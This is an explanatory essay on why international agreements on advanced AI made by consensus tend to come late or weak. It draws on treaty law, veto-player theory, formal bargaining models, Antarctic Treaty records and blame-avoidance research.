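# International Agreements on AI Without a Central Authority: Consensus, Blame and the Status Quo

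## How states make decisions without a world government

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), two or more states accept common rules for AI systems or take on joint work, such as research or the exchange of warnings. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. Most of what governments have produced on AI so far is not binding and consists of declarations, principles and voluntary commitments. They have negotiated these texts in the United Nations (UN), in clubs of rich countries such as the G7, and at a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023.

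All of these talks take place without a government above the participating states. Some writers therefore expect agreements on advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems and their successors) to come slowly or not at all. They argue that if every state must agree to a new rule, a few reluctant states can hold it up, and no particular state is held responsible when it fails. Among other writers, some think states cooperate well enough without a ruler, some think AI is dangerous enough to need one, and others think governments will move only after a disaster. Which view is right depends on how states make rules.

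### Anarchy, and rules without a ruler

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce rules, not disorder. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that the parts of a state form a hierarchy, in which ministries, courts and provinces do different jobs and some have the right to command others. No state has a right to command other states or a duty to obey them, and each does much the same jobs for itself. Violence is common inside states too, so Waltz based the contrast on who provides defence. Citizens can leave their defence to public agencies, but states have no agency above them to defend them.

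Waltz called this condition self-help and thought it made cooperation hard even when both sides would benefit. A state offered a good bargain will ask who gains more, because the other side may later turn any extra gain into power. A government considering a joint limit on AI development could have the same worry about a rival.

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar, had published a different view two years earlier in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that states form a society when they recognise some common interests, accept that common rules bind them, and share in running common institutions. These institutions include diplomacy, international law, the balance of power, the special role of the great powers, and even war. Bull was rejecting an older inference, usually traced to Thomas Hobbes, that there can be no society without a ruler. States keep many rules without a central enforcer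 because they want promises to be kept and borders to be stable. Bull described his argument as "an implicit defence of the states system", but he did not think this arrangement ideal or permanent. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), a study of the book, stresses that he offered the argument as a provisional judgement, for "the present time".

Both men accepted that there is no government above states, but they disagreed about how much follows from that. AI doesn't fit neatly into either view, because it is partly a matter of trade and product safety, where states have many working rules, and partly a matter of military power, where they have fewer.

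### What a national government can do

A national parliament can pass a law on AI testing by a single vote, and even the companies that lobbied against it must comply. The government pays its inspectors out of taxes and can use the police and courts against a firm that refuses. If the government does the job badly, voters can remove it.

The UN has few of the features of a national government. Member states fund its regular budget through contributions set by the General Assembly, where every member has a seat. A state that falls two years behind can lose its Assembly vote, but nobody can seize the money. UN peacekeepers are soldiers and police on loan from member states. No electorate can vote the organisation out, and this affects blame, which here means holding an identifiable actor responsible for a failure so that it faces consequences. A minister can lose office over a failed law, but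 it is much less clear who loses anything over a failed negotiation.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

States have written down their rules for making treaties in a treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under the convention a treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever name its drafters give it. It comes to bind a state in stages:

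1. Negotiation. Representatives settle the text and adopt it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can do this by virtue of their office, while most other envoys need a document of authority, known as "full powers". Adoption fixes the wording and does not yet oblige anyone to carry it out.
2. Signature. In most large treaties this signals an intention to join. The signatory must not defeat the purpose of the treaty in the meantime.
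3. Ratification. With this act the state consents to be bound, usually after some approval at home. In the United States that means two-thirds of the Senate.
4. Entry into force. The treaty normally sets a threshold, such as a number of ratifications. Once enough states have met it, those that have consented become "parties". Everyone else is a "third state" and owes nothing under the treaty without its own consent.
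5. Withdrawal. Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty asks for three months, with a statement of the extraordinary events that prompted the decision.

The stages can take years, as they did for the convention itself. A conference in Vienna adopted the text on 22 May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980, after thirty-five states had joined. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it.

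Changing a treaty also depends on consent. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and the rest remain bound by the old text. Custom, meaning settled practice that states accept as law, is a partial exception to the need for consent because it can bind a state that never signed anything. But custom usually forms slowly, and a state that objects to it consistently from the start is generally not bound by it.

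### Four ways of deciding

States have to adopt a text before they can ratify it, and international bodies have different rules for adoption. The rules differ most in what one unwilling member can do.

| Rule | A decision passes if | Effect of abstaining | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | no member formally objects | none; silence lets the decision through | Conference on Disarmament, Geneva |
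| Unanimity | every member votes in favour, or every member voting does | blocks under the strict form only | Council of the European Union, on tax |
| Majority voting | more than half of those voting are in favour | the abstainer drops out of the count | UN General Assembly, on ordinary questions |
| Majority with a veto | nine of fifteen members are in favour and no permanent member is against | does not count as a veto, but adds nothing towards the nine | UN Security Council, on matters of substance |

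A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision. The UN Charter gives Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States a veto in the Security Council. When a body decides by consensus, every member has the same power, though it isn't written down as a privilege.

The word "consensus" also covers two quite different situations. In the General Assembly each state has one vote, and committees decide by a majority of the members present and voting, according to a United Nations note on their rules. Members try for consensus first, but if that fails, any of them can ask for a vote. Under United Nations (2020) guidance, this remained possible even during the months when the pandemic kept delegates out of the hall. An objector therefore has reason to settle, because it knows the others can outvote it. In the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum of sixty-five states, the others cannot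 outvote an objector.

The Arms Trade Treaty covers the international sale of conventional weapons. According to *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, the conference that negotiated it had to adopt the text by consensus, and on 28 March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. Days later, the General Assembly, which could adopt it without consensus, did so by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Each state still had to decide whether to ratify the treaty.

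Governments have reasons for keeping a consensus rule that lets three states block more than 150. UNODA's *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office on practice since 1978, describes the choice as a balance between progress and the legitimacy of outcomes everyone has accepted. In *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, Kahler (2026) adds that many governments insist on large forums because they do not want to leave important decisions to an oligarchy of powerful states. He acknowledges that these forums lead to delay and deadlock, citing the failure of the Doha round of world trade talks and the long negotiation of a treaty on pandemic preparedness.

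### Bodies that can bind an unwilling member

UN General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, so states that lose a vote can ignore the result. A few other bodies can bind members that disagree.

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any of its five permanent members can veto these measures. Decisions that pass bind all UN members, including those without a seat on the Council, but the Council depends on member states to carry them out.

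The European Union goes further, though only among its twenty-seven members. Its Council passes most laws if 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, vote in favour. Outvoted governments must still apply the law, and the Union's court can fine them if they do not. But the Union can act only in fields that its members have assigned to it by treaty. Tax and most foreign policy still require unanimity, and a member can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

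In the World Trade Organization, a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, including the one that won. But appointing the judges who hear appeals requires consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The United States did so for several years, and in December 2019 the appeals body no longer had enough judges to hear new cases.

Members accepted all these powers when they joined. States can therefore consent once to a procedure, rather than to each decision it produces, and later be bound by rules they dislike. Outside Europe, they have seldom agreed to this when their security is at stake, except on terms that let the strongest states block decisions.

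### What states might agree on about AI

The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts forty-nine proposals for new international bodies on AI into seven models. Five kinds of agreement matter here, and they require very different things of the states that join.

The least demanding form of cooperation is shared science, in which a panel of experts tells governments what AI systems can do and what the risks are, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. France and Canada proposed such a panel in 2018, and the proposal became the Global Partnership on AI. Roberts, a critic in the review, points out that the climate panel followed almost two decades of multilateral assessments, and that AI has no comparable history.

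Under an agreement on incident warnings, states would tell one another about accidents and near misses. In 2023, Mulgan and others suggested that a Global AI Observatory keep a standard database of incidents and a register of crucial systems.

Testing standards would give countries common methods for checking a system before release. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, several governments founded institutes to do this work, but the commitment proved shaky. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that within two years the British and American institutes had new names and the summit series had replaced "safety" in its title with "action".

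Limits on development would restrict some AI systems or forbid them outright. Each party must be able to verify that the others are keeping the agreement, so proposals are often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Chesterman thinks the main gap in global AI governance is the lack of red lines on development, above all against AI that people could not control or contain. Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman is reviewing, doubts that bans on particular techniques can work, since many techniques have both civilian and military uses. Maas would regulate capabilities instead.

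Weapons rules would cover weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and the use of AI in the command of nuclear forces.

A state can join a science panel while giving up almost nothing, and the panel can do useful work even if some states stay away. A limit on AI development affects both security and profit, and it could become worthless to the other states if one leading state refuses. The pessimistic argument therefore applies most strongly to limits and weapons rules, and only weakly to shared science.

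### The argument in steps

No single author makes the whole argument, but its parts fit together as follows.

1. No central authority stands above states, so with few exceptions a new rule binds a state only if that state has consented, either to the rule or to a body that can impose it. Waltz describes the missing authority, and the law of treaties supplies the requirement of consent.
2. Large international bodies therefore tend to decide important matters by consensus, which gives each member a veto. Kahler describes both the habit and the reasons governments have for it.
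3. If the members fail to agree, the default outcome is that existing rules stay as they are. Consensus thus has a status quo bias: it tends to leave those rules in place even when most members want change.
4. When a body fails to act, no identifiable actor pays much for the failure, so the members are under little pressure to do better. Chesterman comes near this point when he objects to talk of what "we" should do about AI, a word that hides which states and companies have the power to act.
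5. For advanced AI the default outcome is that development continues under few binding international rules, and waiting may be costly. On the present state of the rules Chesterman is blunt: he calls the international response fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding".

Agreements on advanced AI that depend on consensus-based international bodies will probably come late, in a weak form, or not at all, and those responsible will suffer few of the consequences.

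## Why consensus favours leaving the rules as they are

Under consensus, each government compares a proposal with what would happen without it. A government that prefers having no agreement can block the proposal by objecting, even if most other states would gain from it. A proposal therefore passes only if every government either prefers it to no agreement or has some other reason not to object.

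### The least willing state sets the limit

A recent formal model of this comparison comes from van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*. Each member in the model can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. The proposal passes if nobody vetoes, so it can pass without a single active supporter. The model uses the word "bite" for how much a proposal demands of the members it affects, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the members know one another's positions, the most demanding proposal that can pass has a bite of

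x* = min{1, min_i x̄_i}

Here x̄_i is the largest bite that member i will let pass, and min_i is the smallest of these limits across all members. The 1 only keeps the result on the scale. The result doesn't depend on how many members are on each side, so a member with a very low limit has the same effect whether it is alone or has fifty allies.

Suppose seven states are negotiating a limit on training AI systems, where 0 means no limit and 1 means a complete halt. The strictest limits they would accept are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

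| Rule | States that must accept | Strictest limit that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 7 | 0.1 |
| Five of seven | 5 | 0.6 |
| Simple majority | 4 | 0.7 |

The average of the seven positions is about 0.63, close to what either kind of vote would produce. Consensus produces the position of one state. The result would rise to 0.5 if that state left the talks, but it would not change if the four keenest states became keener.

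A larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low limit. Suppose a proposal goes to 128 states, roughly the membership of the convention whose 2026 conference was due to take up autonomous weapons. If each state independently accepts with probability 0.98, the chance that all of them accept is 0.98 to the power of 128, or about 7.5 per cent. For even odds, each state would have to accept with a probability of about 0.995.

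Governments don't decide independently, though. Allies coordinate, small states often follow their regional group, and diplomats redraft a text until the likely objectors will accept it. If the 128 states formed ten blocs that each accepted or refused as one, a 0.98 chance of acceptance per bloc would give about an 82 per cent chance of consensus. The 7.5 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast for any real conference, but it shows how fast small risks of refusal add up when governments decide independently.

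### What can move a reluctant state

A state's limit can change. In one version of the model, van Elteren and Kleshnina derive it from four quantities:

x̄_i = (b_i + c_i + βL_i) / g_i

If the proposal passes, the state loses g_i for each unit of bite. It gains b_i from the group reaching a decision at all. If it vetoes, it loses c_i immediately and risks losing future cooperation worth βL_i, where L_i is the undiscounted loss and β discounts it for delay and for the chance that the relationship ends anyway.

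The most reluctant of the seven states might have g = 1, b = 0.02, c = 0.03 and βL = 0.05, which gives its limit of 0.1. If the other six could make a veto worse for it by 0.4, for example by threatening its trade, its limit would rise to 0.5. Pressing it further would achieve nothing, because another state's limit is also 0.5.

Governments do put this kind of pressure on one another. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) describes how Britain resisted European rules on pollution from large combustion plants in the 1980s, when the decision required unanimity. Other governments compensated Britain's partners until Britain was alone in its opposition, and it then gave way. The outcome depended on whether Britain was willing to keep refusing alone, and it had many other matters to settle with the same neighbours.

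Threats of lasting retaliation are less reliable. Van Elteren and Kleshnina examine two members who take turns to make proposals. If a proposal of bite x passes, the proposer gains x and the other member loses x. A member who vetoes a proposal loses c. If only the present round matters, the other member accepts any bite up to c. If a veto would end real cooperation for good, so that the two would pass only empty texts, that member accepts any bite up to c(1 + δ), because it wants to keep its own turns as proposer. Here δ is the weight it gives the next round compared with this one. With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, its limit rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

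After a veto, whoever makes the next proposal would do better to offer a modest measure than to keep proposing empty texts. Both members can foresee this, so the threat of empty texts is not credible. It would be credible if the rules restricted which proposals members can make or penalised departures from the agreed one. Diplomats value the freedom to weaken a text because it helps them reach agreement, but that freedom also makes it harder to punish a state that holds out.

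### Least ambition and least change

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal stated the basic idea, which he called the "law of the least ambitious program", in a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz explain that Underdal assumed international decisions need the consent of the states they apply to, and that each state considers only the consequences for itself. If an arrangement needs all the significant parties, and they judge it purely on its merits, they will go no further than "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The condition about merits matters because a government may accept a measure it dislikes in return for something else.

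In 1998 Underdal narrowed his "law of the least ambitious programme", arguing that only a "pivotal" party, one the others cannot do without, has a veto in practice. For example, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force even though the United States had rejected it.

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988) examined what happens after governments reach an agreement. He compared the European Community with West Germany, where the federal government ran many programmes jointly with the states (Länder) and needed their unanimous or nearly unanimous consent. Governments that fail to agree on a first common policy can each still act alone, but once they have a policy they cannot easily leave, failure to agree on a change leaves it in force. A single government that still prefers the policy can then keep it in place, even as circumstances change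 and the policy suits them less well.

The Common Agricultural Policy was Scharpf's main European example. France wanted to sell food in West Germany, and West Germany wanted to protect its farmers' incomes, so the original bargain opened the market and fixed prices far above the world level. Farmers produced more than they could sell, and the Community had to buy the surplus. By 1984 the policy accounted for 65 per cent of the Community's spending. Britain and West Germany, which paid in more than they got back, pressed for restraint. The members agreed on a fairly permissive milk quota and a cut in border subsidies, and West Germany soon used its own money to compensate its farmers.

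George Tsebelis, a political scientist then at the University of California, extended the reasoning to political systems of every kind. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Each player prefers some set of outcomes to the status quo, and change is possible only where all these sets overlap. Adding a veto player can shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. The overlap also shrinks as the players' preferences move apart.

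A newcomer whose preferences lie between those of the existing players makes no difference, and Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". In the seven-state example, an eighth state with a limit of 0.4 would be absorbed, because the state with a limit of 0.1 already keeps the group below 0.4. So the size of a forum can matter less than its spread of opinion, and a hundred like-minded states might settle a question that three states could not if two of them were rivals.

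These accounts differ over which side the rule helps. Underdal expected the least ambitious programme to win, whereas Scharpf's and Tsebelis's reasoning implies that the rule favours the status quo, however ambitious it is. Hovi and Sprinz show that this difference matters in practice, using the sanctions the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq for invading Kuwait in 1990. The veto initially helped the sceptics, because any permanent member could have stopped the Council from imposing sanctions. Once the sanctions were in force, it helped their supporters, because any permanent member could stop the Council from lifting them. The unanimity rule similarly protected the European Court of Justice when Britain proposed to curb its powers in 1996 and 1997.

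Consensus tends to favour the status quo, but not always. Hovi and Sprinz imagine two members who both prefer either of two reforms to no change. If the weaker reform comes to a vote first, the member who wants the stronger one can safely veto it, because the other member will then accept the stronger reform rather than have none. An AI agreement reached by consensus therefore needn't be weak. It will be weak when at least one state whose consent is required is fairly content with no agreement.

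### The Antarctic record

The members of the Antarctic Treaty have governed the continent by consensus for more than sixty years. Any member with decision-making rights can block a substantive measure if it attends the meeting. Van Elteren and Kleshnina collected the 1,595 working papers that members had submitted since 1991 and compared 366 that proposed either revising an existing arrangement or creating a new one.

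Members adopted 80 per cent of the revisions (220 of 276) at the meeting where they were submitted, compared with 38 per cent of the new proposals. Another 30 per cent of the new proposals were deferred or referred elsewhere, 24 per cent ended in agreement without a formal instrument, and only 7 per cent ended in a recorded failure to agree.

One explanation, based on the model, is that a revision usually requires only a little more of members than they have already accepted, so it may stay below everyone's limit. Other explanations also fit. The treaty's environmental rules require scheduled reviews of management plans, so many revisions are routine. New proposals may be broader, or may set precedents that worry some members. Revisions also exclude the most contentious subjects, because only an arrangement that has already passed can be revised.

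The gap between revisions and new proposals fell from 42 percentage points to 28 after adjustment for the period, the paper's route through the agenda and whether it concerned a particular site. The gap also narrowed with time. In a narrower sample of papers that sought a formal instrument, 97 per cent of revisions and 83 per cent of new proposals had produced one within two meetings, and under some ways of coding the papers the remaining difference could be due to chance. Revisions might also be easier in a body that decides by majority, but the comparison doesn't include one. The Antarctic figures are therefore better evidence that new rules come late under consensus than that they never come.

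Some proposals do stay blocked. In 2022 all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the emperor penguin, but the committee could not recommend it. China, which opposed that protection, co-sponsored a revised management plan for a single penguin colony in 2025, which passed. In 2026 members again put off a decision on protecting the species as a whole.

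Sponsors of a proposal can sometimes win consensus by asking for less. In the related commission that manages Southern Ocean fisheries, the sponsors of a marine reserve in the Ross Sea began seeking approval in 2012 and kept revising their proposal. They met China's concerns in 2015 and Russia's remaining ones in 2016, when the commission adopted the proposal. The sponsors of another reserve, off East Antarctica, cut their proposal from seven areas to three, but it was still a draft in 2025.

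A long list of adopted measures is also weak evidence that members firmly support them. Antarctic Treaty members adopted binding measures on insurance for tourism in 2004, liability for environmental damage in 2005 and the landing of ship passengers in 2009. None has entered into force, because some governments have not finished approving them.

van Elteren and Kleshnina found a similar gap in simulations, where pairs of simple learning programs bargained with each other for two million rounds. In one setting the pairs agreed in 95 per cent of the final rounds, yet in only 0.3 per cent of pairs had both programs learned rules that neither could gain by breaking. Different starting values raised that figure to almost 40 per cent, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up.

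### Voting rules and output in other organisations

Estimates of how many international bodies give each member a veto depend on whether one counts written rules or actual practice. In the environmental data that Hovi and Sprinz report, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 per cent of formal decision rules and 79 per cent of the rules in actual use. Many delegates who could call a vote evidently prefer not to. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 266 organisations in 2004, of which 35 per cent decided by unanimity or consensus. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a "widespread and abrupt increase" in the use of consensus.

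If vetoes slow organisations down, organisations that give them up should make more decisions. Sommerer and colleagues tested this on the main decision-making bodies of 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. They scored each body for "pooling", the degree to which its members had replaced vetoes with majority voting. They then compared the number of decisions it made each year with its own average for all earlier years. This avoids comparing the European Union, which makes hundreds of decisions a year, with the International Whaling Commission, which makes only a handful.

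More pooling went with more output in the long run. An increase in pooling from the first quartile to the third was associated with a rise of 0.14 on the output index. After the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 extended majority voting in the European Union, the index rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, equivalent to about 120 more decisions.

The result is modest and somewhat fragile. The level of pooling had no clear effect in the short run. In bodies that had relied on consensus, extending majority voting was associated with lower output at first, as in the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991. The long-run effect also loses statistical significance without adjustments for differences between years or between organisations. The index counts decisions without measuring what they achieve, so a hundred technical notices count for more than one important treaty. The study supports the claim that vetoes reduce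 output over time, but it can't settle whether majority voting would produce a strong rule on a subject over which great powers disagree.

### Why governments keep the rule

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard defence of unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). If every member must agree, the group acts only when at least one member gains and none loses. They accepted that requiring unanimity makes decisions harder to reach. Protection from loss matters a good deal to a small state, which has few other ways to stop a coalition of larger ones.

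Scharpf objected that this defence of unanimity holds only for a first agreement. Once the members have a common policy, unanimity also lets one of them impose a loss on all the others by refusing to change a rule that has stopped working.

In a more recent defence of unanimity, *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) argue that without an enforcer, it may be the best rule that members will actually respect. They model a joint action that works only if every member takes part, like a limit on AI development that one leading state could make worthless. In their two-state example, when both states act, a state that favours the action gains 0.5 overall and a state that opposes it loses 0.2. If one is in favour and the other against, acting together therefore leaves them 0.3 better off in total. But if the two never meet again, the opponent will not act,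 whatever the result of a vote.

A state that opposes a measure might still comply if it expected to be on the winning side later. Suppose two states are each equally likely to be for or against any future measure, and they act whenever at least one is in favour. Each then gains 0.2 a round on average. If a refusal would end the arrangement for good, a state will accept a loss of 0.2 today only if it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. If the states are less patient than that, they cannot sustain any rule better than unanimity.

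In the general model, majority voting can last where governments are stable, decisions are frequent and members tend to want the same things. Where these conditions are only partly met, an organisation does best with majority votes on minor matters and unanimity on high-stakes ones. A limit on advanced AI has high stakes and would have to bind rivals, so the model suggests unanimity.

If Maggi and Morelli are right, the figures of 0.6 and 0.7 in the seven-state example are partly illusory. Five states could adopt a limit of 0.6, but the two they outvoted might ignore it.

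The model assumes that members choose their voting rule without knowing which side they will take in later disputes, but the leading AI states already have a fair idea. A state that expects to lose most of the votes has even less reason to comply, so the model probably overstates the case for majority voting. The model also implies that organisations move from unanimity to majority rule and never back. Gould's finding that consensus has spread fits poorly with this, unless most of the bodies concerned had previously required unanimity.

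Powerful states can still dominate negotiations that require consensus. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) examines the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization. Members formally have the same right to object, but the United States and the European Community dominated the agenda. They also used their power outside the rules to conclude rounds of talks, with results that favoured them. Steinberg calls this arrangement "organized hypocrisy" and argues that the consensus rule has lasted partly because the discussions it requires give powerful states information they use to set the agenda.

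A powerful state can make vetoing more damaging for weaker states, which raises their limits in the earlier formula. Few states can do the same to a powerful one. Consensus therefore protects great powers more than small states, contrary to the usual defence of the rule.

### Frozen rules and a moving technology

When talks on AI fail, the consensus rule leaves existing rules in place, but companies go on building more capable systems. By contrast, when trade talks fail, tariffs stay as they were and trade the next year is usually much like trade the year before. A government that blocks an AI treaty may say it is being cautious, and the law does not change, but in practice the government has chosen continued development under whatever rules each country sets for itself.

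The London institute Chatham House described this default in March 2026. It said competition between the United States and China had stalled talks on global rules, while industry estimates put that year's investment by the largest cloud computing companies at $527 billion. It said the United States is reluctant to agree to global rules because it is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself. China is reluctant, it said, because it cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers that encode what a system has learned. Chatham House also warned that consensus in the UN could reduce any text on AI to the lowest common denominator, a criticism others had already made of the UN's Global Digital Compact.

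Having these two states at the bottom of the scale is a problem because both are pivotal in Underdal's sense, at least for a limit on the most capable systems, and both are hard to pressure in the ways that worked on Britain in the 1980s.

The default keeps changing, and the limits that states will accept change with it. A government that is falling behind may become willing to accept stricter rules if the lack of an agreement looks worse to it each year, while one that is pulling ahead may become less willing. If both sides come to fear accidents or loss of control more than each other, both will accept stricter rules. Delay can therefore help or hurt the chances of agreement, and the veto model alone is not enough to predict which. Meanwhile, the systems that an eventual agreement would have to cover become more capable.

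Once reached, an agreement would face the problem Scharpf described. Suppose a treaty capped the computing power a developer could use to train one system. As methods improve, developers can get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed cap would allow more capable systems every year. Any party that preferred this could refuse to lower the cap. The drafters could instead write a cap that falls each year unless the parties agree to stop it, so that a single objector could keep the stricter rule in force. But the most reluctant governments would foresee this and have a good reason not to accept the treaty.

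## Why international bodies are hard to blame for inaction

Fear of public blame might deter a government from blocking a rule on AI. People who say that international bodies escape blame may mean any of three things. One is that so many members share the responsibility that none seems answerable for the result. Another is that the body has no power to act, so blaming it would be unfair. The third is that everyone knows who failed, but nobody can punish them by voting or by any other means.

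Publishing each government's position would help when it is unclear who is responsible for inaction, and giving an international body more power would help when it is unable to act. Neither would be enough if nobody can punish the government responsible.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. A minister may have had no way of preventing a subordinate's mistake, and blaming the whole organisation makes an official who argued against the decision as guilty as the one who made it.

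Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, asks whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He uses these tests to reject several common excuses, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient act present, the outcome would not have happened without it.

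Suppose two states object to a limit on AI development in a body that decides by consensus. Each can truthfully say that its consent would have changed nothing, because the other would still have objected. By Thompson's test both are causes, since either objection was enough to stop the limit. A lone objector doesn't have this excuse, because the limit would have passed if it had not objected. Under majority voting, a proposal that fails by twenty votes would have failed even if any one state had switched its vote. In principle, consensus therefore makes it easier than majority voting to say who stopped a proposal.

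Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility "void", where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. When real negotiations fail, responsibility usually looks fragmented. One government may refuse inspections, another may insist on an exemption for its armed forces, and a third may send envoys without the authority to settle anything.

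Thompson advises describing the failure more precisely. Investigators may be unable to name one person who caused all the environmental harm from an oil spill, but they can find out who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well. Similarly, nobody in particular "failed to govern AI", but one government may have struck out a specific clause. Thompson accepts that even after investigators have given everyone their share of the blame, the harm may be much larger than the shares added together.

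### Whether the UN can bear blame

The political theorist Toni Erskine (2004), in *Blood on the UN's hands*, asked whether it makes sense to say that the UN has moral duties and deserves blame for neglecting them. She thought it could, but only with care. In later work on military intervention, Erskine, in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*, lists five features that let an organisation bear duties of its own:

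- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities
- a way of making decisions that can commit it to a course some or all of its members did not favour
- the means to carry out those decisions
- an identity that lasts over time
- a conception of itself as a unit

A body can be blamed for inaction only if it can act deliberately as a unit and is free enough from outside constraints to do what the duty requires. "The international community" does not qualify, because it cannot take unified, deliberate action. Erskine thinks blaming it does harm, because people then miss the chance to find out what went wrong. Chesterman similarly objects to talk of what "we" should do about AI.

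In *The UN's Moral Responsibility in the 'Spill-Over' of Genocide*, Kovras (2011) applies Erskine's criteria for moral agency to the UN and concludes that it can meet them. The UN has a legal personality separate from its members, a charter that sets out how it makes decisions, a staff with its own habits and aims, and missions that act in its name. Kovras also reports the scholar Chris Brown's objection that the permanent members of the Security Council may put their own interests before the common good, and that when one of them uses its veto, the UN no longer has a procedure for turning its members' views into a decision.

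Erskine (2020) accepts much of this argument, calling the UN a "transient" moral agent in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Possibility of Institutional Learning*. A veto replaces majority voting with a requirement for unanimity, which undermines both the UN's capacity to decide and the case for treating it as an agent separate from its members. An abstention by a permanent member does not have this effect. By the same reasoning, a body that always decides by consensus can hardly deserve blame when one member stops a proposal, and the blame belongs to that member instead.

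In 1994 the UN had a peacekeeping mission in Rwanda but failed to stop extremists from killing some 800,000 people. An independent inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, reported in December 1999, and its findings are summarised in United Nations (2000). Before the mission began, a reconnaissance team estimated that it needed 4,500 troops, but the UN Secretariat recommended 2,548 because it believed the Security Council would not support more. In January 1994 the force commander warned headquarters about the prospects for violence. Officials should have passed the warning to the Council but did not. After the killing began, the Council cut the force to about a tenth of its original strength.

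Many people and bodies were involved, but the inquiry could still name offices and decisions. It held the Secretary-General, the Secretariat, the Security Council, the mission and the wider membership responsible. It also thought that a force of 2,500 should have been able to stop the massacres or at least limit them. Brown's objection does not excuse the Council in this case, because no veto stopped it from acting and its members voted unanimously to reduce the force.

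The Secretariat had a better excuse, since it could not send troops that governments would not provide. Carlsson told the Council that the countries that sent no troops were culpable too, and the Dutch representative said that these were the great majority of UN members. Blaming "the UN" for the lack of troops therefore shifts responsibility away from the governments that had them and did not send them.

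Few of those responsible faced consequences. Kofi Annan had run the UN's peacekeeping department in 1994, and the inquiry criticised how the department's leaders handled the January warning. He was Secretary-General by the time the inquiry reported. He accepted its conclusions in full, and the member states gave him a second term in 2001. The governments that had refused to send troops faced no penalty.

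### What the record of a consensus leaves out

Politicians have strong reasons to stay out of such inquiries. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that they care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward subjects off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing decisions to someone else, or joining the winning side. Consensus gives them good opportunities to join the winning side, because a government can let a proposal pass without stating its view.

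The model of consensus by van Elteren and Kleshnina includes a cost of taking a public position. Suppose that speaking for or against a proposal costs a state 0.5, that a veto costs a further 0.25, and that the state gains 0.5 whenever the group reaches a decision. Three states with very different views may then all stay silent:

- A state that values the proposal at 0.3 says nothing, because speaking in favour would cost it 0.5.
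- A state that would lose 1.0 if the proposal passed also says nothing, because a veto would cost it 1.25 in all.
- A state that would lose 1.5 would be 0.25 better off with a veto today, but it stays silent if it expects to lose at least that much in later cooperation.

All three leave the same record. Detailed minutes can narrow the uncertainty but not remove it. If the minutes of 100 adopted decisions show that someone stood aside in ten cases and that everyone spoke in favour in twenty-five, then someone stood aside in between ten and seventy-five cases. Without such minutes, the number could be anywhere from zero to 100.

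A government that objects to an agreement can also ask for a weaker text and then let it pass. The result is harder to blame on anyone than an open veto, because no government has blocked the agreement, all of them can welcome it, and only someone who has followed the drafts can tell who removed a provision such as inspections.

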